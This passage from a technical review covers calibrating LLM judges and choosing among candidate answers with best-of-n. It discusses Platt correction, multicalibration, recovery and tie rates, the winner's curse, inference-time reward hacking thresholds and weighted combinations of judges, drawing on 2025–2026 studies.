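The second method worked better. Gemma's verdicts matched the majority of the simulated votes 87.1% of the time, compared with 83.1% for the first method and 80.7% for untrained token probabilities. Li and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of pairs. The order within each pair also mattered less after training. Qwen gave the same verdict in both orders on 90% of pairs, up from 65% with untrained token probabilities.

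The Gemma results also show why we shouldn't choose between methods by ECE. The judge with a simple fitted correction had a slightly lower ECE than the trained judge (0.083 against 0.088). But the trained judge had a much better Brier score (0.095 against 0.122), because it was better at predicting which answer would win.

There is less evidence from real people. On about 1,000 pairs that three human experts had each rated, the trained Gemma judge matched the majority 73.2% of the time, compared with a previously published 66.5% for GPT-4. Li and colleagues didn't report whether the Gemma judge's probabilities matched the experts' votes. Simulated personas may agree with each other more or less than people do, so a developer who uses them for training should still fit and test a final correction on human votes.

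*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* trains a judge's whole score distribution. For each labelled pair, training increases the probability that a score drawn for the preferred answer is higher than one drawn for the other. An optional second method uses labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" to push scores into the ranges 7–9, 4–6 or 1–3 respectively, which gives a score some meaning on its own.

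On RewardBench, the ECE was 0.267 for an untrained 32-billion-parameter model, 0.106 after training on preferences, and 0.052 with the quality labels added. The test grouped the scores into the same three levels and compared them with labels that GPT-4o and people had checked. The 0.052 therefore measures the judge's calibration on an answer's quality level and doesn't show that the judge can predict how many people would prefer one good answer to another.

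### Why one correction can't improve the ranking

A Platt correction with a positive slope doesn't change the order of a judge's scores. Suppose three candidates have raw probabilities of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60 of satisfying a user. The correction from the earlier example changes these to 0.75, 0.63 and 0.54, so best-of-n still returns the first candidate. Any increasing correction preserves the order, however many labels were used to fit it. If the judge scores the wrong answer highest, even a perfect correction will lower that answer's probability without changing its rank.

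An offset can change a label without changing the ranking. With Agnihotri and Kapoor's correction, an answer needs a raw probability of about 0.63 to reach a corrected 0.50. An answer with a raw 0.55 therefore goes from "probably correct" to "probably incorrect", but it keeps its place among the other answers. (How to choose such cut-offs is a matter for moderation.)

Correcting individual verdicts before adding them up can change a ranking of language models, though the effect may be small. Kargi and Salinas used their corrected probabilities to estimate each model's Elo rating, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. The correction reduced the average error against ratings from human votes from 45.9 points to 17.9, but it changed the rank correlation with the human ranking by at most 0.012 for any judge. The uncorrected judges had mostly put the models in the right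 order but exaggerated the distances between them.

A correction can change which answer wins only if it uses something besides the judge's score. Suppose a judge gives the longer of two answers a probability of 0.60, or log-odds of 0.41. If human labels show that the judge overvalues longer answers by 0.6 on the log-odds scale, the corrected log-odds are −0.19 and the probability falls to 0.45, so the shorter answer wins. The developer doesn't need to know how much length should count, because the labels show how much more it counts for the judge than for the raters.

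The same approach works for topics and groups of raters. A judge might need a large correction on medical questions and almost none on recipes. Experts and beginners might disagree about detailed answers, so the same judge score could lead to different choices for each group. Calibrating for each group requires labels from both, and the system has to know which group a user belongs to.

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) automates the search for such groups. Its method, CaLLM, starts with the judge's stated confidence and an embedding, a list of numbers that represents how the two answers differ in content. It uses these to look for kinds of pairs on which the judge is systematically overconfident or underconfident, and corrects the confidence for all of them together. This is multicalibration, which requires probabilities to be calibrated within many overlapping groups as well as on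 average.

Corrections of this kind can raise accuracy. Suppose CaLLM reverses the verdict on 10% of pairs and gives the new choice a probability of 0.6 on average. If those probabilities are right, accuracy on the reversed pairs rises from 40% to 60%, which adds two points overall. Across five preference datasets, CaLLM raised accuracy by an average of 4.6 points over the uncorrected judge. On every dataset, it matched or beat four other methods, including averaging over answer orders and adjusting for length. It also had lower calibration error within groups than ordinary corrections fitted to the same labels. Giving CaLLM explicit information about position, length and model family further reduced the error within those groups.

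Some of the gain in accuracy may come from learning people's preferences directly rather than from removing bias. With an embedding and tens of thousands of labels, CaLLM can learn which answers people prefer, much as a new judge would. Consistent with this, the improvement was largest on the biggest datasets and small on MT-Bench, which had only 709 comparisons. Averaging over answer orders uses no labels, so it was at a disadvantage in the comparison.

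A developer with a few hundred labels should begin by fitting a single slope to all of them. Splitting 300 labels among ten topics would leave 30 for each, and the observed agreement on 30 items can easily be off by 15 points. An adjustment for length or topic is worth keeping if it lowers the Brier score on held-out prompts. The developer should also check each group separately, because gains on common topics can improve the overall score even when predictions on a rare topic get worse.

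## Testing whether the judge can pick the best of several answers

Best-of-n depends on how the judge orders several answers to the same prompt. A judge can agree well with raters overall and still order them badly, because it may know which prompts tend to get good answers without knowing which answer to a given prompt is best. Suppose a judge scores two answers to an easy prompt and two to a hard one:

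| Prompt | Answer | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 0.90 | 85 |
| Easy | B | 0.80 | 90 |
| Hard | C | 0.30 | 25 |
| Hard | D | 0.20 | 30 |

The correlation between score and quality is 0.97, yet the judge picks the worse answer both times.

The within-prompt correlation shows this. To compute it, the developer subtracts each prompt's average score from its answers' scores, does the same for quality, and correlates the differences. Answer A's quality is 0.05 above the average for its prompt, but its score is 2.5 points below the average. The other three answers are reversed in the same way, so the correlation is −1.

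### Ties, top-1 accuracy and recovery

Top-1 accuracy is how often the judge picks the best of several answers to a prompt. With four answers, random choice would be right 25% of the time. Top-1 accuracy is stricter than pairwise accuracy because the judge fails if it ranks even one other answer above the best. The tie rate is the share of pairs of answers to the same prompt that the judge scores equally.

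Top-1 accuracy treats a near miss and a disaster alike. Recovery measures how much quality the judge's choices add, as a share of the possible gain over random choice:

recovery = (quality of judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of best answers − quality of random picks)

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gives an example with four answers of quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Each quality is an average over all prompts. Random choice averages 0.7425, so a perfect judge gains 0.1575. If the judge gives all four answers the same score, the system has to choose at random and recovers none of that gain.

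If the judge finds the best answer 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other three at random, the average quality of its picks is 0.774 and its recovery is 20%. A judge that always picked the second-best answer would have a recovery of −27%, because that answer's quality, 0.70, is below the average for random picks.

### A moderate correlation with poor selection

Landesberg tested best-of-four selection on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. For each prompt, two answers came from the same Llama 3.3 70B setup, one from that model with different instructions, and one from the larger Llama 3.1 405B. The judge, which the paper identifies as a 2025 version of GPT-5, scored each answer separately from 0 to 100.

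| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Overall correlation with the reference scores | 0.47 |
| Within-prompt correlation | 0.27 |
| Tie rate | 66.5% |
| Top-1 accuracy | 31.6% |
| Recovery | 21.0% |

Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. Differences between answers to the same prompt therefore contributed only about 0.06 of the 0.47 overall correlation.

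The reference scores, which Landesberg took unchanged from the dataset, may not reflect human opinion. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes a matching dataset, with 5,000 Arena prompts and the same sources of answers, in which the reference scores came from GPT-5. The 2026 benchmark probably uses those scores, although Landesberg doesn't say so. If it does, the "best" answer is the one GPT-5 rated highest, and the judge and the reference are the same model. A correlation of 0.47 would be surprisingly low between two sets of scores from the same model, so the description of the judge or this inference about the reference scores may be wrong.

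Other labels give some support for the main finding. On 512 maths problems with answers marked correct or incorrect, the overall correlation was 0.38, the within-prompt correlation was 0.30, and recovery was 30%. On 300 prompts from HelpSteer2, where people rated the answers, the within-prompt correlation was 0.62, but recovery was only 49.5% when choosing between two answers.

Landesberg also compared five judges on 500 of the Arena prompts:

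| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Overall correlation overstates how well each of these judges selects, but it's still useful for choosing between them because it ranks them in the same order as recovery does. *RewardBench 2* (2025) similarly found that judges' average scores on its benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with their best-of-n results on other tasks.

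Recovery is also close to the within-prompt correlation for all five judges. The two are equal in an idealised case with normally distributed quality, random judge errors and no ties. If scores and quality are on the same scale and their correlation is ρ, an answer whose score is z above average has an expected quality ρz above average. The judge's top pick therefore gains, on average, ρ times as much as the true best answer. Real judges can differ greatly from this idealised case, so developers should measure recovery directly.

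### What to do about ties

The judge in the main benchmark could give any whole-number score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different scores. At least two answers shared the top score on 99% of prompts, so the final choice was usually partly random.

A finer scoring scale doesn't necessarily help. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs with a 9-point scale and 20% with a 99-point scale. In Landesberg's simulation, reducing continuous scores to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%, which suggests that 20 levels are enough. The bigger problem seems to be that the judge uses the same few scores for similar answers.

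The mean of the judge's score distribution can separate many of these answers. On the pairs where GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on the 9-point scale, the mean favoured the answer labelled as better 72% of the time. If the provider hides token probabilities, the developer can average the scores from several runs instead. On a set of 500 prompts, averaging five runs reduced the share with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%. But accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, because breaking a tie helps only when it puts the best answer first.

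Much of that small gain is available with less computation. In a simulation, Landesberg scored every answer once, then repeated the scoring for just the top two if the leader was less than 10 points ahead. Accuracy was 51.0% with an average of 7.7 judge calls per prompt, compared with 20 for five full runs.

Correcting the scores can also break ties without improving the judge's preferences. Across the five judges, a correction that included answer length raised recovery by an average of 2.6 points. But when the corrected scores and the reference both favoured an answer, they agreed 3.7 points less often than before the correction. A correction that only rescaled the scores raised the overall correlation by about 23% but left recovery almost unchanged, as expected, because it preserved the order of the scores.

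Frequent ties also make the gap between the top two scores a poor guide to which prompts need a stronger judge. Landesberg simulated sending a quarter of the prompts to a perfect judge. Choosing the prompts with the smallest gaps captured 5% of the possible improvement over choosing at random. Landesberg also asked the original judge for a 95% confidence interval around each score. Choosing the prompts with the widest intervals captured 26%.

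### Scoring separately or comparing directly

Another way to avoid ties is to show the judge two answers together and ask which is better. Landesberg tried this on 7,000 pairs and then in three best-of-four tests:

| Test | Recovery with separate scores | Recovery with direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Best of two, 7,000 pairs | 21.1% | 61.2% |
| Best of four, incomplete comparisons, 3,741 prompts | 20.7% | 51.3% |
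| Best of four, all six comparisons, GPT-4.1-mini, 100 prompts | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| Best of four, all six comparisons, GPT-5, 40 prompts | 79.8% | 68.6% |

In the best-of-two test, having the judge compare the two answers directly instead of scoring them separately cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9%. Separate scoring had produced ties on 3,662 pairs where the reference favoured one answer. When the judge compared these pairs directly, it almost always chose a winner, and it was right 78.5% of the time. It could evidently tell many of these answers apart, even though it had given them equal scores.

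The 61.2% is probably too high an estimate for ordinary use, because 500 of the pairs were controls that set a normal answer against a deliberately bad one. Recovery depends on the size of the quality gap, so these easy pairs affect it disproportionately. They also raised the figure for separate scores, so the difference between the two methods is more informative than either figure alone.

The gain did not carry over reliably to picking the best of four answers. In the larger test, only 0.02% of prompts had comparisons for all six pairs of answers. When the judge did compare every pair, it did worse than when it scored each answer separately, and it used more than twice as many tokens. Those samples are small, and GPT-5's 79.8% is hard to reconcile with the 21.0% reported for it in the main benchmark. Still, these results are reason enough not to assume that comparing answers is always better.

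Direct comparison can make a judge's biases worse. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) found in *The Comparative Trap* that judges favored long answers and an authoritative tone more strongly in pairwise evaluation. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), adding a distracting feature to one of two equally good answers changed pairwise verdicts more often than it changed separate scores. Comparison therefore seems most useful when the judge can detect real differences in quality that its scores don't reflect.

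Judging every pair also takes many comparisons. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a knockout tournament, which can choose among 16 answers with 15 comparisons, but one wrong verdict can eliminate the best answer. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by giving every answer a minimum number of comparisons before using the rest on answers with similar results. A win counts for more when the judge rates the two answers further apart. On code and maths, where models judged their own answers, this method raised accuracy by up to 10% compared with scoring each answer separately.

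Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, got better results still by having the judge score answers in random groups of four, repeating this with new groups and averaging the scores. With 128 candidates, the best accuracy on maths and puzzles was 2 to 7 points higher than with the strongest alternative, while on code the methods were about equal. Groups of eight added more systematic error on code, perhaps because the judge had too much to compare at once.

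With more judging, accuracy levelled off an average of 14.3 points below what a perfect judge would have achieved with the same candidates. The remaining gap was about 9 points when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose among eight of its own attempts at computer tasks.

Buvanesh and colleagues explain this by splitting ranking error into two parts. Let p be the probability that the judge ranks a particular wrong answer above a particular correct one:

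p = p² + p(1 − p)

The first term is the squared bias, which is large when the judge consistently ranks the wrong answer first. The second is the variance, which is large when its top choice changes from run to run. Suppose a judge tends to score a wrong answer slightly higher, ranking it first in 60% of single runs. The squared bias is 0.36 and the variance is 0.24. Averaging many runs pushes that 60% towards 100%, which removes the variance but makes the mistake almost certain. The researchers estimate that with enough repetition, bias would account for 91–99% of the remaining ranking error. In a preliminary test, using a different model as the judge reduced this bias.

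### Similar drafts and larger sets

Candidates that are easy to tell apart make a judge look better at selection than it is. When Landesberg added the deliberately bad answer to the candidates for each of the 5,000 prompts, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery rose from 21.0% to 67.2%, even though the judge was no better at choosing among the other four.

Drafts from a single model are usually much more alike. In a test on 24 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini chose among four answers from Llama 3.3 70B, with GPT-5.2 providing the reference scores. The overall correlation was 0.70, but recovery was only 2.2%. The recovery figure is very uncertain with so few prompts, but this set-up is the closest to how developers normally use best-of-n.

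*Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges on research agents, systems that search for information over many steps and write a report. The researchers took runs that were sound at a chosen point and inserted one error there, such as misreading a source or leaving out evidence. The judge had to give the original a higher score than the altered version. The best judge for each kind of error succeeded on 45.7% of reasoning errors, 54.5% of tool-use errors and 47.5% of errors in the final report. (A tie counted as a failure, so a judge that noticed nothing could score close to zero.)

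Accuracy fell further when the judge had to pick the original from a set that also contained four to seven flawed versions. The drop was largest for the agents' full working and smaller for final reports, which are shorter and easier to compare.

Some of that drop is unavoidable. A judge that picked the better answer over each flawed version 80% of the time, independently, would pick it over all five only 33% of the time. The results therefore show why a developer can't use accuracy on pairs to estimate success at best-of-n, though not that judges become less perceptive when there are more candidates.

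### Running a selection audit

An audit should test the judge on the same kind of choice it will make in use. The developer samples prompts from real traffic and generates answers with the model, instructions and randomness settings that users will get. The number of answers per prompt should also match the planned system.

Existing benchmarks can't replace this step. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on other models' outputs may mislead when those outputs differ substantially from the ones the judge will score. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) likewise treats agreement on human-written stories and on a model's own stories as different measurements.

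About 200 prompts with four answers each is a reasonable start. Landesberg's 95% interval for recovery was about 2 points either way with 5,000 labelled prompts and 6 points with about 500, which implies about 9 points with 200. Human ratings vary more than stored scores, so the interval may be wider with human raters. If the result is close to the developer's threshold, using 500 prompts would narrow the interval. As with agreement figures, the intervals should come from resampling whole prompts.

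At least four people should rate every answer. They should see all the answers to a prompt together, in random order and without the judge's scores. The raters should be users or experts, depending on whose judgement the judge is meant to follow. With 200 prompts and four answers to each, four raters would give 3,200 ratings. A stronger model is a poor substitute for the raters because it may share the judge's biases.

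Noisy ratings make recovery look too low. Even if four answers are equally good, one will usually get the highest average rating by chance, and the calculation will treat its lead as a gain the judge missed. A human baseline avoids this problem. For each prompt, the developer holds out each rater in turn and uses the average of the other three to score that person's favourite answer, the judge's pick and a random pick. The results might look like this:

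| Who or what chooses | Average rating from the other three people, out of 5 | Gain over random |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 3.60 | 0 |
| Longest answer | 3.66 | 0.06 |
| Judge | 3.80 | 0.20 |
| Held-out person | 3.90 | 0.30 |

Here the judge's picks get two-thirds of the gain that a person's would. They also clearly beat always picking the longest answer, so the judge isn't just rewarding length.

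For questions with a definite final answer, the developer should also compare the judge with majority voting, which returns the most common answer. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) found that judges helped most when fewer than a quarter of the candidates were correct. When at least a quarter were correct, voting beat the judge by 4.0 points with 6 candidates and by 8.2 points with 16.

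Before looking at the results, the developer should decide how large a gain would justify generating and judging the extra answers. The judge is worth using if it beats the simpler methods and the lower end of the interval for its gain is above that threshold. High recovery alone isn't enough, because recovering half of a tiny possible gain may not justify four times as much computation for generation.

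Landesberg suggests that best-of-four becomes useful at a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4, where recovery is near 50%. This is only a rough guide, because the same estimates put recovery at 25% for a correlation of 0.17, but recovery on the main benchmark was only 21.0% at a correlation of 0.27.

The developer should repeat the audit whenever the judge or the answering model changes. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels to check whether a correction fitted on one model's answers gives the right average for another's. With that smaller check, the developer can detect that the judge overrates the new model, but not whether it picks the best answer. If the judge fails the full audit, the system can return the first answer it generates, which is as good on average as a random choice among four and takes a quarter of the compute.

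## Setting how strongly to select by the judge's score

A judge that passes a selection audit with four candidates may still do harm when selecting from 64, so the developer has to choose how many candidates to draw and whether to always return the top-scored one.

### The winner's curse

In best-of-n selection, an answer can come first because it is good or because the judge overrates it, so the top-scored answer is overrated more often than an ordinary one. Auctions have the same problem, since the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated what the item was worth.

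*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the size of the effect. It concerns systems that propose several changes to themselves and keep the one that measures best, but the arithmetic also applies to choosing among answers:

overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ_n

Here σ is the standard deviation of the judge's scores for answers to one prompt, and h² is the share of the variance in those scores that reflects real differences in quality. κ_n is the average value of the highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for 16. The formula assumes that quality and the judge's errors are normally distributed. Any error that affects all the candidates equally is in addition to the formula's result.

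Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and half of their variance reflects real differences in quality. The highest-scoring of four answers scores about 10.3 points above average but is only 5.1 points better. The highest-scoring of 16 scores 17.7 points above average and is 8.8 points better. Selecting from more answers makes the judge overestimate the chosen answer by more, but the chosen answer is also better.

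Random errors make the selected answer's score too high, but they don't make selection harmful. Adding candidates lowers the quality of the selected answer only if the judge's mistakes are concentrated among its highest scores, for example because it scores a confident wrong answer above every honest one.

### Rechecking calibration on selected answers

A judge can be well calibrated on ordinary answers and badly overconfident about the ones it selects. Suppose half of a system's prompts are easy and half are hard. On easy prompts, the judge gives 50% of answers a 0.9 probability of being good, and 98% of those are good. On hard prompts, it gives only 10% of answers that score, and 50% of those are good. All other answers score lower.

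Before selection, five in six answers scored 0.9 come from easy prompts, and 90% of all answers with that score are good, so the score is calibrated. Suppose the system now draws 16 answers per prompt and returns the one with the highest score. Almost every easy prompt has at least one answer scored 0.9, but so do 81% of hard prompts. Hard prompts now supply 45% of the returned answers scored 0.9, and only 76% of all returned answers with that score are good.

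The original calibration averaged over easy and hard prompts, and selection changed the mix, even though the judge and the answering model stayed the same. Platt scaling fitted on ordinary answers can't prevent this. It also has little data at the high scores, where accuracy matters most. The average winner among 64 candidates is at about the 98th percentile, and a random sample of 500 answers contains only about eight or ten that high.

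The developer rechecks calibration by running the whole system on new prompts with the planned number of candidates. People then label the delivered answer and one random draft for each prompt, without knowing which is which. If the judge's probabilities match the labels on the random drafts but not on the delivered answers, selection caused the miscalibration. With 200 prompts, the 95% interval for the share of good answers is about 6 percentage points either way, which is narrow enough to distinguish 76% from 90%. The developer can then refit the correction on delivered answers alone, and must check it again if the number of candidates changes.

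The labels have to come from a source that played no part in the selection. Scoring the winner again with the same judge removes only random variation between runs and leaves any systematic mistake in place. Zhou used an answer key for maths problems and unit tests for programs, which the judge had no access to. With best-of-n and no training, these checks revealed a gap between the judge's approval and true accuracy on both competition maths and programming problems.

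### A worked example of the hacking threshold

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines the hacking threshold as the selection strength beyond which the true reward falls while the proxy reward still rises. The analysis replaces each judge score with its percentile among the scores of answers the base model would write, so a score higher than 97% of them becomes 0.97. This percentile, u, is spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and using it doesn't change which answer best-of-n picks.

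Suppose the true reward of an answer at percentile u of the judge's scores, with u between 0 and 1, is u − 0.5u^10. The second term is tiny for most answers, so a higher score usually means a better answer. But that term grows quickly near the top, so the true reward peaks at about 0.75 around the 84th percentile and drops to 0.5 for the answer the judge scores highest.

The highest of n uniform draws has an average of n/(n + 1), and its tenth power has an average of n/(n + 10). The average true reward of best-of-n is therefore:

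n/(n + 1) − 0.5n/(n + 10)

| Candidates (n) | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | Divergence from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.455 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.583 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.657 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 0.857 | 0.670 | 0.96 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 0.633 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 0.985 | 0.552 | 3.17 |

The hacking threshold is six candidates. A developer who watched only the proxy reward would see it improve steadily up to 64 candidates, even though more than half of the gain in true reward is lost by then. The peak in true reward is fairly flat, so using slightly too few candidates loses little of the gain. Four candidates achieve 94% of the possible gain with a third less computation.

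The last column is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far selection has moved the system's answers from those of the base model. For each delivered answer, one takes the logarithm of how many times more likely selection has made it, and then averages over delivered answers. For best-of-n this gives:

KL divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula uses the natural logarithm. It assumes that the system draws candidates independently and that no two different answers get the same score. A judge that produces many ties selects less strongly, so the actual divergence is smaller than the formula gives, and it is zero if every answer gets the same score.

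The formula doesn't depend on the judge's quality. Best-of-16 has a divergence of 1.84 whether the judge is perfect or scores answers by an irrelevant feature. The divergence measures how much influence the judge has, but you need true-reward labels to determine whether that influence helps.

### Soft best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson

Many alignment methods are designed to raise the proxy reward while keeping the divergence small. If the developer penalizes divergence at a fixed rate, the ideal solution multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by e^(λ × score) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A larger λ means stronger selection. The system can't calculate these probabilities exactly, because the rescaling requires a sum over every possible answer.

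Soft best-of-n approximates it with a sample. The system draws n answers, scores them, and picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). If three candidates score 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, their chances are 39%, 34% and 27% with λ at 1, and 80%, 18% and 2% with λ at 10. With λ at 0, all candidates are equally likely, and as λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n.

Soft selection limits the damage from a judge that overrates a few answers, but it still requires generating all n candidates. In the worked example, the best λ for 64 candidates raises the average true reward from 0.55 to about 0.66. Ordinary best-of-6 does slightly better with less than a tenth as many candidates. Soft selection makes most sense when the system already has many candidates, or when a developer wants to adjust the selection strength more finely than whole-number values of n allow.

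Khalaf and colleagues introduced Best-of-Poisson, which has only one setting, the mean μ of a Poisson distribution. For each prompt, the system draws a number from that distribution, adds one so that there is always an answer, generates that many candidates and returns the one with the highest score. The average number of candidates is μ + 1. When the judge's scores are uniformly distributed, the method almost matches the ideal solution, with a divergence at most 0.007 higher for the same average proxy reward.

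This closeness to the ideal concerns the proxy reward. The average true reward of Best-of-Poisson is a weighted average of the true rewards of best-of-n at different values of n, so it can never exceed that of the best fixed n. A developer who cares only about true reward has no reason to prefer it. It is more useful for imitating the output of reinforcement learning with a given divergence penalty, without training a model.

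### Finding the threshold with HedgeTune

HedgeTune, the tuning procedure from the same work, looks for the setting at which slightly stronger selection would no longer change the average true reward. For best-of-n, it works as follows:

1. Collect a sample of the base model's answers with both the judge's scores and true rewards.
2. Convert the judge's scores to percentiles.
3. For a trial value of n, estimate how the average true reward would change if n increased slightly.
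4. Adjust n until the estimated change is zero, and round to the nearest whole number.

The third step uses the fact that increasing n makes high percentiles more likely and low ones less likely. With n at 6, the dividing line is at about the 85th percentile. The condition for the threshold is:

∫ r(u) × (1 + n ln u) × u^(n−1) du = 0

Here r(u) is the average true reward at percentile u, and the integral runs from 0 to 1. In the worked example, the solution is 6.28, which rounds to 6. For soft best-of-n, the program simulates many sets of candidates and looks for the λ at which a higher percentile is no longer associated with a higher true reward, when candidates are weighted by their probability of selection. Best-of-Poisson has its own version of the integral.

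The procedure needs true rewards, but it doesn't need access to the language model. Khalaf and colleagues suggest a stronger judge as one source of these rewards. This reduces the labelling, but the result then protects only against mistakes the stronger judge doesn't share.

They also offer a theorem about the shape of the curve. It requires that stronger selection always favours higher-scored answers over lower-scored ones in a smooth way, and that the true reward is bounded and never negative. Best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson meet the first condition. The guarantee doesn't cover soft best-of-n, which the researchers found harder to tune. According to the theorem, the average true reward has at most one turning point, which leaves four possible outcomes:

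| Outcome | What happens to the true reward as selection gets stronger | Sensible setting |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | It keeps rising | As many candidates as the budget allows |
| Reward hacking | It rises, then falls | The turning point |
| Reward grokking | It falls, then rises | No selection or very strong selection, whichever tests better |
| Immediate decline | It falls from the start | No selection |

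In the third case, the turning point is the worst setting, and a program that searches only for zero change would return it. The developer has to compare the result with weaker and stronger selection before using it.

The theorem is also too strong as stated. If the true reward is u − u^10 + 0.2u^100, which is bounded and never negative, the average for best-of-n rises to 0.53 at three candidates, falls to 0.18 at about 170, and then rises again towards 0.20, so it has two turning points. The claim does hold for best-of-n if the true reward rises and then falls only once as the percentile increases, as in the worked example, but a developer can't know in advance whether it does.

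It is therefore safer to look at the whole curve, which takes no special software. Suppose people have rated 16 answers to each of 100 prompts, and the judge has ranked each set of 16. In a random draw of four answers from a set, the judge's top-ranked answer is selected whenever it is drawn, which happens 25% of the time. The second-ranked answer is selected 20% of the time, when it is drawn and the top-ranked one isn't. Weighting each human rating by its answer's chance of selection gives the average true reward for best-of-4. Repeating the calculation for other values of n gives the curve up to 16 from the same labels, but larger values need new ratings.

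### How often hacking appeared in experiments

Khalaf and colleagues first created the problem deliberately by generating 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and reversing the judge's ranking among the best of them. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once there were around 50 candidates.

They then trained small judges, with 44 million parameters, on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. A 1.4-billion-parameter model generated 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs the true reward rose and then fell, and tuning any of the three methods avoided the fall. In others the judge's scores conflicted with the true reward throughout, and it was best not to select at all. The "true" reward came from a larger reward model trained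 on human preferences, so the experiment shows how one model's scores diverge from another's. The judges were also far weaker than those now in use, so the experiment is better evidence that hacking can happen than of how many candidates it takes.

### When ordinary best-of-n is good enough

Sriraman and Block reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-n by measuring its win rate, the probability that the delivered answer is better than a fresh answer from the base model, with ties counting as half. They measure the judge's error as the share of random pairs it misorders. If that error is small, best-of-n with a well-chosen n achieves the highest win rate theoretically possible and needs no more samples than any other method. Earlier researchers found best-of-n inferior to a more complicated method, but they measured average reward and assumed that the judge's scores were close to the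 true rewards in absolute terms.

The choice of n, the number of candidates, matters a great deal, because even a judge with 98% pairwise accuracy can make a system worse if n is too large. A judge would get only 2% of random pairs wrong if it ranked answers perfectly except for the worst 1%, which it scored above everything else. With four candidates, the answer it selects would beat a fresh one 77% of the time, and with ten, 82% of the time. With 100 candidates, at least one of the terrible answers would usually be present, and the win rate would fall to 37%, below the 50% expected without selection.

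Sriraman and Block propose a variant that prevents this by penalising selection that makes some answers far more likely than under the base model. They prove that its performance doesn't decay as the number of candidates grows. A simple version of the idea is to generate many candidates and return one at random from the judge's top tenth, so that no answer becomes more than about ten times as likely as before. With the judge just described, nine in ten of the returned answers would be very good, and the win rate would stay at about 86% however many candidates there were.

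Halder and Pehlevan (2025), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, study a simpler setting in which they can calculate the error exactly. Each answer is a number, and the answering model's guesses are scattered around its own estimate of the truth. The judge scores each guess by its squared distance from a target number. The system draws k guesses and picks one at random, favoring those with better scores. More guesses always help if the judge's target is close to the truth, but if it is far away, the error grows past some best number of guesses. For a fixed number of guesses, there is also a best strength of selection, which is higher for better judges.

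Soft selection moves the average of the model's guesses only part of the way towards the judge's target, so the best target differs from the truth. Suppose the truth is 10, the model's guesses centre on 8, and selection moves the average halfway to the target. A target of 10 then produces an average of 9, while a target of 12 produces 10. A judge tuned for one selection strength may therefore be wrong for another.

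In slides for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Halder and Pehlevan give two conditions that also apply outside this simple world. Gentle selection helps if candidates with higher scores tend to have smaller errors. Strong selection becomes risky if candidates with unusually high or low scores tend to have the largest errors. A developer can check both conditions on a labelled sample.

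The researchers tested their predictions on small language models answering grade-school maths problems, and again found a best number of samples and a best softness. With a nearly ideal judge, their measure of error fell in proportion to k^−0.187 for Llama 3 8B and k^−0.063 for a small DeepSeek model, where k is the number of samples. Doubling the number of samples therefore removed only about 12% and 4% of the error, compared with 75% in the simplest version of the theory.

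These analyses are compatible, although they differ on whether the system should return the top-scored answer or choose more softly. Softer selection helps when the number of candidates is already too large for the judge. If the developer can choose the number of candidates, always returning the top-scored answer can work just as well.

### Combining several judges with tuned weights

A developer can also improve the score itself by combining several models. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) multiply each model's score by its own weight and add up the results, a method called a "sharpened logarithmic opinion pool" (SLOP). The weights don't have to add up to 1, and a negative weight makes a high score from that model count against an answer. Larger weights overall make selection stronger, so tuning the weights sets both the balance between judges and the selection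 strength.

Tuning the weights requires candidates with known true rewards. All weights start at 1. The program calculates the chance of selecting each candidate and the resulting average true reward, then repeatedly nudges the weights to raise that average. An optional penalty keeps the weights from growing without limit.

In the main experiment, four small language models served as the judges, each scoring a maths solution by the average log-probability it gave to the solution's tokens. One of the four also wrote the candidates. The researchers tuned the weights on 200 questions and tested them on 1,119 others. Averaged over 20 to 200 candidates, accuracy was:

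| Model writing the answers | Single answer | Best of the best-of-n baselines | SLOP, soft selection | SLOP, top-scored answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 60.1% | 62.8% |
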